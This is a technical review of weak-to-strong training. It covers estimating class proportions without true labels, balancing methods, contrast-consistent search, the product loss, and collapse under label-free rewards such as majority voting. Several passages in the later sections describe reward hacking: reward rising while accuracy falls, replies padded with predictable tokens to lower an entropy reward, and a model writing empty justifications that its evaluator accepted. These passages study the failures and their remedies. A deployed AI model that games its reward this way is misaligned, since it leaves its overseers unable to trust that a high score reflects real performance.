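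Experiments on four image datasets showed the same pattern. The researchers paired five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students and trained only their final layers. When the supervisor was trained on balanced groups, raising the minority share of the student's data increased the student's advantage over the supervisor. When the supervisor was trained on skewed groups, making the student's data more balanced reduced that advantage, so a balanced dataset was not always best for the student.

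These results concern groups, not classes, so they don't test the class-balanced threshold. A batch can contain equal numbers of water birds and land birds with any mix of backgrounds. Suppose the classes are equal in size and 95% of the birds in each have their usual background. A student that sorts the photographs by background produces perfectly balanced labels and is 95% accurate, but it gets every bird in the minority group wrong. A correct class prior can't reveal this failure, which barely lowers overall accuracy. Accuracy on the minority group would reveal it, but measuring that requires knowing which examples belong to the group.

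Liu, Dong and Lei propose a remedy that doesn't need group labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the weak labels less than cross-entropy does. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the minority group. The method works partly because this selection brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's, even though it also skews them.

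## Estimating class proportions without true labels

A balancing method needs a good estimate of the true class proportions, because a wrong prior creates wrong labels. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues advise computing the prior from the weak model's predictions, and their released code uses the mean weak label. The resulting prior can be exactly right or off by more than 30 percentage points, depending on whether the weak model is calibrated on the data it labels.

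### The mean of calibrated labels

Let s be the supervisor's soft label for an example and y its true label. Calibration means that a share s of the examples labeled s belong to class 1, or P(y = 1 | s) = s. Therefore

mean of s = mean of P(y = 1 | s)

mean of P(y = 1 | s) = P(y = 1) = π

The first line uses calibration, and the second averages over all values of s to get the true share π. For example, if 40% of examples have a label of 0.7 and 60% have a label of 0.2, class 1 makes up 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of the data. The supervisor doesn't have to be accurate. If 10% of examples are positive, a supervisor that labels every example 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and gives π exactly, although it can't tell any two examples apart.

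Hard labels carry no such guarantee. Hardening that supervisor's labels at 0.5 turns them all into 0, for an estimate of 0%.

Burns and colleagues report good calibration under favorable conditions, where the class proportions were already known and were the same in the supervisor's training data as in the data it labeled.

A supervisor's labels stop being calibrated when the class proportions change. Suppose a supervisor trained on balanced data labels each example either 0.7 or 0.3. Positives get 0.7 in 70% of cases and negatives in 30%, so both labels are calibrated on balanced data. If only 10% of the new data are positive, 34% of examples get 0.7 and the rest get 0.3. The mean label is then 0.436, more than four times the true share of positives. In the demonstration experiments of *QuaPy* (2021), a software package for estimating class proportions, averaging soft labels and counting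 hard ones both overestimated the share of positives when they were rare.

Some calibration methods also leave the average prediction wrong when the class proportions haven't changed. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by a single number, chosen on labeled data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 and found a systematic gap between the average prediction and the true class proportions, even on test data from the same source. A single number can change how confident the model is but can't correct a bias towards one class, so bias-corrected calibration adds a separate adjustment for each class.

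### Correcting a count of hard labels

Hard labels can still give the right answer if the supervisor's error rates are known. The supervisor in the example has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 70% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 30%. With 10% positives, the share of examples it labels positive is

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34

Nearly four fifths of these positive labels are false because negatives are so common. If a student were trained with a 34% quota, at least 24% of its pseudo-labels would be wrong.

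In general, the observed share is r = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR. Solving for π gives

π = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR) = (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30) = 0.10

The same correction works for soft labels if the average soft label in each class replaces the corresponding rate. In the example, the average is 0.58 for positives, 0.42 for negatives and 0.436 overall, so π = (0.436 − 0.42)/(0.58 − 0.42) = 0.10.

With more than two classes, a confusion matrix C replaces the two rates. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of class j that the classifier assigns to class i. If μ lists the true proportions and r the shares of predictions in each class, then

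r = Cμ, so μ = C⁻¹r

In the two-class example, C has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and predicted shares of (0.34, 0.66) give true shares of (0.10, 0.90).

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this method black-box shift estimation and prove that its estimates converge to the true class proportions as the data grow. They train a classifier on half of the labeled data, measure its confusion matrix C on the other half, and then run it on the unlabeled data. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as C has an inverse.

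C has no inverse if the classifier never predicts some class or treats two classes identically. Lipton and colleagues suggest using soft predictions for a class that is never the top prediction, and they also suggest merging classes. Sampling noise can make an estimated share negative, and they then set it to zero.

Their bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios between new and old proportions grows with

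(1/σ²)·(‖w‖²·log n / n + K·log m / m)

Here n is the number of labeled examples, m the number of unlabeled ones, K the number of classes, and w the list of true ratios. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix after weighting each column by its class's share of the labeled data. It is near zero when the classifier can barely separate some of the classes. Halving σ quadruples the bound, so such a classifier needs far more data for the same bound.

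### Expectation maximization

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the proportions from soft predictions instead. They use expectation maximization (EM), a general method that alternates between guessing hidden values, here the true classes, and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them:

1. Start with the class proportions in the classifier's training data.
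2. For each new example, multiply the original predicted probability of each class by its estimated share divided by its training share. Rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Average the adjusted predictions over all the new examples to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Step 2 resembles distribution alignment, but it divides by the training proportions rather than by the model's recent average.

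With the labels of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate starts at 50%. In the first round, step 2 leaves the labels unchanged, so step 3 gives their plain mean, 43.6%. In the second round, the labels become 0.64 and 0.25, which average 38.3%. The estimate is 27.6% after five rounds and 13.5% after twenty, and eventually settles at 10%. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their main simulation, where the classifiers were about 90% accurate. Stopping that early with a weak supervisor could leave most of the error in place.

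EM treats the original predictions as true probabilities, so it needs good calibration. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) notes that EM does worse than black-box shift estimation when applied naively. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) say in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that it does better with bias-corrected calibration. They add that EM needs calibrated probabilities for every class, not only for the top prediction.

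### When the supervisor's errors change

Both methods assume label shift, meaning that the class proportions change while the examples within each class look the same. This is plausible for a disease outbreak, where more patients are ill but each case has the usual symptoms. Under label shift, a classifier's error rates for each class stay the same on the new data. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), EM also works under a slightly weaker condition, where the examples within each class may change as long as the ratio between the classes' probability densities at each input stays the same.

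Both methods also need some trusted labels, either to measure the confusion matrix or to check calibration. These labels should come from examples that the supervisor did not train on, because its error rates on its own training examples would look too low. In weak-to-strong training, researchers could set aside part of the labeled half of the data before training the supervisor on the rest of that half.

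The table shows what happens if the trusted labels give rates of 70% and 30% but the supervisor's rates on the new data differ. The true share is 10% throughout.

| TPR on new data | FPR on new data | Share labeled positive | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 35% | 38.5% | 21% |
| 70% | 25% | 29.5% | −1%, set to 0% |

Small changes in the false-positive rate matter most because most examples are negative. Using an estimate of zero as a quota would be especially harmful because it would make every pseudo-label negative.

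The label shift assumption may fail where weak-to-strong training matters most. Trusted labels are easiest to get for questions that people can check, while the student may train on harder ones. Burns and colleagues point out that weak supervisors may naturally do well on easy examples and badly on hard ones. If so, rates measured on easy questions would overstate the supervisors' accuracy on hard ones.

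Lipton and colleagues propose a check that needs no new labels. It weights the old labeled examples by the estimated ratios, then compares their features with those of the new examples. Under label shift, the two sets of features should match apart from sampling noise. A clear mismatch suggests that the examples within a class have changed or that the estimate is wrong.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the supervisor's two rates are nearly equal. An error of one percentage point in the observed share moves the estimate by 2.5 points when the rates are 70% and 30%, but by 25 points when they are 52% and 48%. If the rates are equal, the observed share is the same whatever the true proportions are.

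### Accuracy in published comparisons

Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on balanced data and tested them on data with different class proportions. The first four rows use artificial data, and the last three use medical records.

| Data | True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Artificial | 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
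| Artificial | 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Artificial | 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

On the artificial data, both methods give estimates biased towards the training share of 50%. One likely reason for the confusion-matrix method's bias is that Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the networks' training data, which made the false-positive rate look too low and the correction too small.

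An imperfect estimate can still be useful for adjusting predictions. With 10% positives, the EM estimate was 14.7%, but adjusting the network's predictions with it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share. The error in the estimate lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points because a small adjustment changes the predicted class only for examples near the boundary. Using the same estimate as a quota, with 14.7% of examples labeled positive, would make at least 4.7% of the labels wrong.

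*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 estimators on 40 datasets with many combinations of training and test proportions. Its error measure is the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. The table shows half the average of this sum, which is the minimum share of labels that would be wrong if a balancing method enforced the estimate exactly.

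| Estimator | Two classes | Three to five classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting hard labels | 26% | 35% |
| Averaging soft predictions | 24% | 28% |
| Confusion-matrix correction | 14% | 19% |
| EM | 6–7% | 14% |
| Median Sweep | 5% | 22% |

Median Sweep applies the two-class correction at many thresholds, skips those where the true and false positive rates are less than 25 percentage points apart, and takes the median of the remaining estimates. It was among the best methods for two classes but did very badly on one dataset whose features were all binary. With more than two classes, it ran separately for each class, which worked much less well.

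These averages include some extreme shifts, such as from 90% positive to none, so smaller shifts should give smaller errors. They still show that counting and averaging the weak labels without correction are both poor choices when the proportions may have changed.

### Estimates made during training

A balancing method can also re-estimate the class proportions during training. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) applies black-box shift estimation repeatedly as new unlabeled data arrive, using the same initial classifier and labeled data each time. The paper warns that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify small errors in the matrix.

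Small batches make this worse. With rates of 70% and 30% and a true share of 10%, an estimate from one batch of 32 has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, even if the rates are known exactly. Using 100 batches reduces the standard error to about 2 points, but the estimate then reacts slowly to changes. Lipton and colleagues describe the same trade-off.

Zhang and colleagues' method, LEIP, estimates class proportions in one pass through the data instead of in repeated rounds like EM. It first counts the predicted classes of the most confident examples. It then takes the remaining examples from most to least confident, adjusts each prediction using the proportions counted so far, and adds the resulting class to the count. Finally, it adjusts all the predictions using the completed count. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, LEIP consistently beat EM.

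LEIP assumes that the classifier is fairly accurate and that nearly all its confident predictions are correct. A weak supervisor may not meet these conditions. If it is seldom confident about a rare class, the first count will understate that class, and the adjustments will push uncertain examples further towards the common class.

*Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) studies a model that learns new classes in a series of tasks. For each task, the paper's method chooses between the class proportions that a pretrained model predicts and an even split. Each option fails on a different dataset when used for every task. On aircraft photographs, where the classes are balanced, always using the predicted proportions lowered average accuracy by about 5 points, because the pretrained model favored certain class names. The method matched the better fixed option or beat it very slightly,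 so it mainly helps by avoiding the worse one.

An earlier approach uses true labels to choose the proportions. *Semi-supervised SVMs for classification with unknown class proportions* (2011) studies web page classification when people build the labeled set by picking some examples from each class, so its proportions differ from those of the real data. It adapts two methods that need a class share, Joachims's support vector machine and label regularization. The support vector machine worked best with few labeled examples when it used the class share that gave the lowest loss on the labeled set. It performed well even when the labeled set and the real data had very different proportions.

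With enough labeled data, the 2011 study got a very good estimate of the class proportions from a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each class as a bell curve and estimates how much of the data belongs to each curve. Both methods performed best with this estimate, and the support vector machine still did better than the other method. In weak-to-strong training, choosing the proportions that best fit the weak labels would tend to select ones skewed in the same direction as the supervisor's labels, so this approach would also need trusted labels.

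Estimating the prior from the student being trained is circular. Suppose the quota for class 1 is the share of examples to which the student gives a class 1 probability above 0.5. A student that puts 70% of examples in class 1 gets a quota of 70%, and its pseudo-labels are the same as with a fixed threshold of 0.5. A student that has collapsed to class 1 gets a quota of 100%, so the quota doesn't correct the collapse.

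Using the student's average prediction as the quota gives the weak labels some influence. With α = 0.75 and hard, evenly split weak labels, a collapsed student has an average prediction of 0.875. Its next targets average 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.78. If the student fits these targets, the next average is 0.71, and the averages eventually approach 0.5, which is the mean weak label and was available from the start.

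EM doesn't fix the problem either, because the confidence loss pushes the student's predictions towards 0 and 1. If a student trained on balanced data predicts a class with probability 0.999, adjusting for a true class share of 10% lowers this only to 0.991. With predictions this extreme, EM returns the student's own class counts.

A confusion matrix measured on trusted labels adds outside evidence, but it must be remeasured as the student changes. It also fails once the student has collapsed, because the true and false positive rates for the predicted class are then both 100% and the correction becomes 0/0.

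### A small audited sample

The most direct alternative is to label a random sample of the student's training data correctly and count the positives. This requires neither calibration nor label shift. The standard error for a sample of n examples is

√(π(1 − π)/n)

If the true share is 10%, the standard error of the estimated share is 3 percentage points with 100 labels and 1.5 points with 400. The approximate 95% range is therefore 4% to 16% with 100 labels and 7% to 13% with 400.

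Labeling the data in use is also more efficient than measuring the supervisor's error rates elsewhere. Suppose researchers use 400 labels on other data, 200 for each class, and measure a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The measured false-positive rate has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and the correction multiplies errors in that rate by 2.25. The estimated share then has a standard error of about 7 points, even if label shift holds exactly and the unlabeled dataset is very large.

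*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates a language model that judges each item several times, and compares estimates made with and without true labels for some of the items. One method infers the class proportions and the error rates together, without any true labels. It overestimated the positive share by 21 percentage points when the judgments separated the classes only weakly. When the model accepted negatives more often than positives, the estimate moved towards 70%, although the true share was 30%, because the method could not identify which class was which. Labeling 10% of the items made the estimates approximately unbiased in both cases.

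The audit can be combined with the weak labels, but a weak supervisor adds little. With a true-positive rate of 70%, a false-positive rate of 30% and a true share of 10%, its hard labels explain only about 6% of the variance in the true labels. For an audit of 400 labels, using the weak labels optimally would lower the standard error only from 1.50 to about 1.45 percentage points.

Very rare classes need larger audits. If 1% of examples are positive, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, which would make the estimated share zero.

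An audit also needs people who can label the sampled examples correctly, and there may be no such people for the tasks weak-to-strong training is meant to address. Leaving out the examples they can't judge makes the sample unrepresentative. If they label everything but mislabel 5% of each class, a class with a true share of 10% appears to have a share of 14% on average, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

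## Paired questions, comparisons and free-form answers

Some tasks fix the class proportions by design, so nobody has to estimate them. In other tasks, even a perfect estimate would help little, because there are far more possible answers than examples in a batch.

### A batch of 32 and 1,000 classes

Burns and colleagues call their balancing step practical only for classification with few classes, and their released code stops with an error unless there are exactly two. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally common classes, as many as there are possible answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. Each class's quota in a batch of 32 would be 0.032 examples, which rounds to zero, so no example could get a pseudo-label.

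A typical batch contains 31 or 32 different classes, which change from batch to batch, so the overall class proportions give almost no information about which classes are in a given batch. Limiting each class to one example per batch would prevent collapse, but about 39% of random batches contain a repeated class, and the limit would force an error in each of them. With two classes, a batch of 32 averages 16 examples per class, but matching that average here would take a batch of 16,000. Optimal transport avoids this problem only by assigning labels across a whole dataset.

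Free-form answers have no list of classes. The answer "12" can be right for a geometry problem and for a question about the months of the year, so knowing how often "12" is correct overall would hardly help a student decide where to use it. Burns and colleagues reduced the task to two classes by asking whether each candidate answer is right, but someone has to supply the candidates.

### Comparisons between two answers

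Burns and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs of replies to a user, running the model separately on each reply to get scores r₁ and r₂. The predicted probability that people prefer the second reply is

p = σ(r₂ − r₁)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a difference of 0 into 0.5 and a difference of 3 into 0.95. A student that gives every reply the same score predicts 0.5 for every pair. That prediction has maximum entropy, so a confidence loss penalizes the constant score.

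The student's scores don't depend on the order of the two replies, so swapping the replies changes p to 1 − p. If the order is random, the average prediction is therefore 0.5 in expectation, whatever the scores, and the student can't always prefer the second reply. The random order matters because if the longer reply always came second, a student that scored replies by length would prefer the second one every time.

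A class-balanced threshold would only add errors here. Burns and colleagues used batches of 220 comparisons. If the student scored every reply perfectly, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would mislabel no pairs, while forcing an even split in each batch would mislabel about 2.7% of them.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, tested a similar structure on small Transformers. Each input was six digits, and the network had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Training used no true labels and rewarded answers that matched the majority of three samples from the same network. Ding counted a run as collapsed if the network ended up giving the same answer to more than three quarters of the training inputs.

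A plain network, which scored each input once, collapsed in 190 of 252 runs. Another version scored each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted one score from the other. It collapsed in none of 168 runs. Ding then added a bias term to this version that shifted every answer in the same direction. With a strong enough bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the subtraction itself prevented the collapse.

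A comparison can still reward the wrong property. If a student's score rises by one point for every 10 words, it assigns a probability of 0.998 to a 120-word reply being better than a 60-word one. When replies are in random order, its average prediction is about 0.5 whatever the scores, so the average doesn't reveal this problem. An average near 0.5 also makes one-class collapse an unlikely explanation for the confidence loss's failure on ChatGPT preference data, provided those replies were in random order.

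The protection disappears if each reply becomes a separate example. For each pair in a public preference dataset, the code that Burns and colleagues released randomly keeps either the preferred reply, labelled 1, or the rejected one, labelled 0. A student can then predict 1 for every reply, so the code needs its batch threshold again.

Burns and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong candidates for each multiple-choice question, so a method could rank the candidates for one question against each other instead of ranking a batch of 32 mostly unrelated examples. With one right and one wrong candidate per question, a perfect ranker would make no errors, compared with 7% when the batch is split at its median.

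### Statements and their negations

Contrast-consistent search builds pairs out of single statements. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), as a way to find out from a model's internal features which statements are true, without using labels. The method pairs each statement with its negation. A small classifier, or probe, reads the features and gives the statement a probability p⁺ of being true and the negation a probability p⁻. The loss for each pair is

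(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, meaning how close the two probabilities come to adding up to one. It rules out calling everything true or everything false, but a probe can still satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time. The confidence term removes that solution by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

| p⁺ and p⁻ on every pair | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
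| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.94 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01, or the reverse | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The best constant answer is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.20, far higher than the loss for a probe that confidently accepts one member of each pair.

The probe could still satisfy both terms of the loss trivially, by detecting the word "not" and calling every negation true and every original statement false. Contrast-consistent search counters this by subtracting the average features of all the statements from those of each statement, and the average features of all the negations from those of each negation. This removes any constant difference that "not" makes to the features.

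For a linear probe, the subtraction also gives statements and their negations the same average logit, which the consistency term pulls towards zero. This is much like fixing the average score of a support vector machine, which only loosely controls how many examples fall in each class, so the statements don't have to be half true and half false.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one. Other properties that reverse under negation, such as whether most people would agree with a statement, can also give a low loss.

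Internal Coherence Maximization, a 2025 method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues, searches for a set of labels that a language model can predict well from one another. Giving every example the same label would do very well on that measure, so the method also penalizes labels that contradict each other under logical rules. Any constant labeling violates a rule that exactly one of two answers must be right, but labeling every answer wrong satisfies a rule that only forbids two conflicting answers from both being right.

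### The product loss

The product loss needs neither pairs nor batch statistics, and it works with any number of classes. If the student gives class k a probability of sₖ and the supervisor gives it wₖ, the target is

targetₖ = sₖᵇ·wₖᵃ / Σⱼ sⱼᵇ·wⱼᵃ

The exponents a and b set the influence of the supervisor and the student, and both are 1 by default in the released code. Training treats the target as a constant. Here is an example with three classes:

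| Class | Student | Supervisor | Product | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.06 |

The target still favors the student's answer, A, but less strongly. If the student fits this target exactly, the next one favors the supervisor's answer, B, with 0.51 to A's 0.43.

With two classes, the target's logit is b times the student's logit plus a times the supervisor's, where a and b are the exponents. If both exponents are 1, training makes the student ever more confident in the class the supervisor rates more likely. If both are 0.5, which gives the geometric mean, the student converges to exactly the weak label. Burns and colleagues found that variants such as the geometric mean gave no boost, as this calculation would suggest.

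Raising b above 1 lets a student keep its own answer. With b = 2 and a = 1, a student that predicts 0.8 against a weak label of 0.3 gets a target of 0.87. But a student that predicts 0.99 for every input would also keep its answer wherever the weak label is above 0.01, so the risk of collapse returns.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the product loss could be adapted for generative tasks, although it did much worse than the main confidence loss in preliminary tests. This would require the supervisor's probabilities, not just its answers, because if the weak label puts all its probability on one answer, the product does too, and the loss reduces to plain training on that answer. Their chess experiments used the supervisor's single most likely move as the weak label, so the product loss would have made no difference there.

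### Agreement and certainty as rewards

Some methods train language models without supervision. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples several answers to each question and rewards those that match the most common one. Other methods reward certainty, for example low average entropy over the tokens of a reply. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) groups both kinds as intrinsic rewards. Both have the same weakness as a confidence loss, because a model can earn the maximum reward by giving every question the same answer with certainty.

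A model can also increase a reward for low average entropy by padding its reply with predictable tokens. If a reply has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.4, adding 100 completely predictable tokens lowers the average to 0.2 without improving the answer.

Under these rewards, a model may settle on one fixed answer for each question, or it may give the same answer to every question. Only the second is one-class collapse. Suppose three questions have the correct answers 12, 40 and 7. A model that answers 12, 40 and 9 in every sample no longer varies its answer to any one question, but it still treats the questions differently. A model that answers 0 to all three every time has collapsed. Both models get the full majority-vote reward on every sample, so distinguishing them requires comparing answers across questions.

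*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyzes how a model's answers to a single question lose variety. It argues that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, which locks in an error if that answer is wrong.

The runs below all used rewards for agreement.

| Model | Training questions | Outcome | Same answer across questions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
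| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 math problems | Nearly the same final answer to every prompt | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science questions | Answered 0 to unrelated questions | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 64 questions with ten options | Mostly the same letter | Mostly |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 AIME problems | Settled answers, with accuracy still high | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 128 math problems | One answer per question on most problems | Not measured |

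*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports the two runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the larger run, each step used 16 problems, with 32 sampled answers per problem. Accuracy on other contests roughly doubled and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, when training had covered at most 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. Accuracy then fell, just as the reward jumped. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, accuracy collapsed only after two full passes.

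*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the science example. By step 846, the model answered 0 to a question about dissolving sucrose and to another about the top speed of a wheel, even though its written reasoning contained the correct answer each time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning had broken down too.

Many other runs got worse without clear evidence of one-class collapse. He et al. found that accuracy rose and then fell under every intrinsic reward they tried, and that the timing depended on the starting model rather than on engineering choices. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models. A model can also lose accuracy by becoming certain of a different wrong answer to each question.

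### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

Ding quotes He and colleagues as finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking, where reward rises as accuracy falls. Ding explains the difference with a model in which each of N questions has two possible answers and a logit of

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v shifts every question towards the same answer, and λ sets the strength of that shift. Each uᵢ gets about 1/N of the training signal, but v gets a contribution from every question. While the model is still unsure of its answers, a small shared bias grows. With more questions, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the bias has more time to grow.

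In simulations where the preferred answer to each question started with a probability of 0.62, collapse became likely above about 540 questions at λ = 0.1 and about 100 at λ = 0.2. No run collapsed when the starting probability was above 0.79, however many questions there were.

The theory was less reliable for real networks. One small Transformer collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, and Ding did not test pretrained language models. Still, the theory could plausibly explain why 64 questions were enough for collapse in Hwang and Hwang's multiple-choice experiment. A preference for one letter affects every question directly, so the shared effect is probably strong.

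### What delayed or prevented collapse

The most direct remedy in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* was to fix the labels in advance, using the original model's majority answers throughout training. A model that answers 0 to every question then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 0. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that reached with labels that changed during training.

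Training on easier problems also helped. The researchers kept the easiest third of the 17,398 problems, chosen either by true accuracy or by how often the original model's samples agreed. Neither subset led to reward hacking over three passes (about 1,090 steps of 16 problems each). This fits Ding's finding that confident models resist collapse, although the majority answer is also more likely to be right on easier problems.

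A few true answers can be enough to decide when to stop training. Holding out 1% of the problems, about 174, identified a stopping point close to the best one for every other test set. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) instead used true answers during training to address a different failure, in which a model learned to write empty justifications that its evaluator accepted. Supplying true answers for 1% of prompts prevented accuracy from dropping late in training.

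*Co-rewarding* also compares answers with the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question, and training was more stable than with ordinary majority voting. But a question and its paraphrase should have the same answer, so a model that always answers 0 still gets the full reward. Pairing a statement with its negation rules out a constant answer, because the two need opposite answers.

Hwang and Hwang rewarded rare answers within each question by adding a bonus of −c·ln(share), where share is the fraction of the question's samples that give the same answer. If seven of eight samples agree, the eighth gets a bonus c·ln 7 larger than the others', which outweighs the majority reward of 1 once c exceeds 0.51.

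They tested this on the 128 math problems. After 200 steps without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that had started with varied answers had the same answer in at least 95% of samples. With the bonus (c = 0.6), the share was at most 2%. The bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct from 56% to 71%, but it lowered single-sample accuracy from 48% to 37%. It stops a model from giving one answer with certainty, whether or not that answer is right, but it still allows the same answer to be the most common on every question, as long as other answers remain common enough.

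A bonus for varied answers across questions targets one-class collapse more directly. Ding added a reward term equal to the entropy of the average prediction in each batch, which is the balance term from mutual information. A small Transformer collapsed in seven of eight runs without the bonus, but in none of 24 runs with a bonus weight of at least 0.5. Accuracy still fell to chance. The networks made confident, balanced predictions, but they divided the inputs by a rule unrelated to the task.
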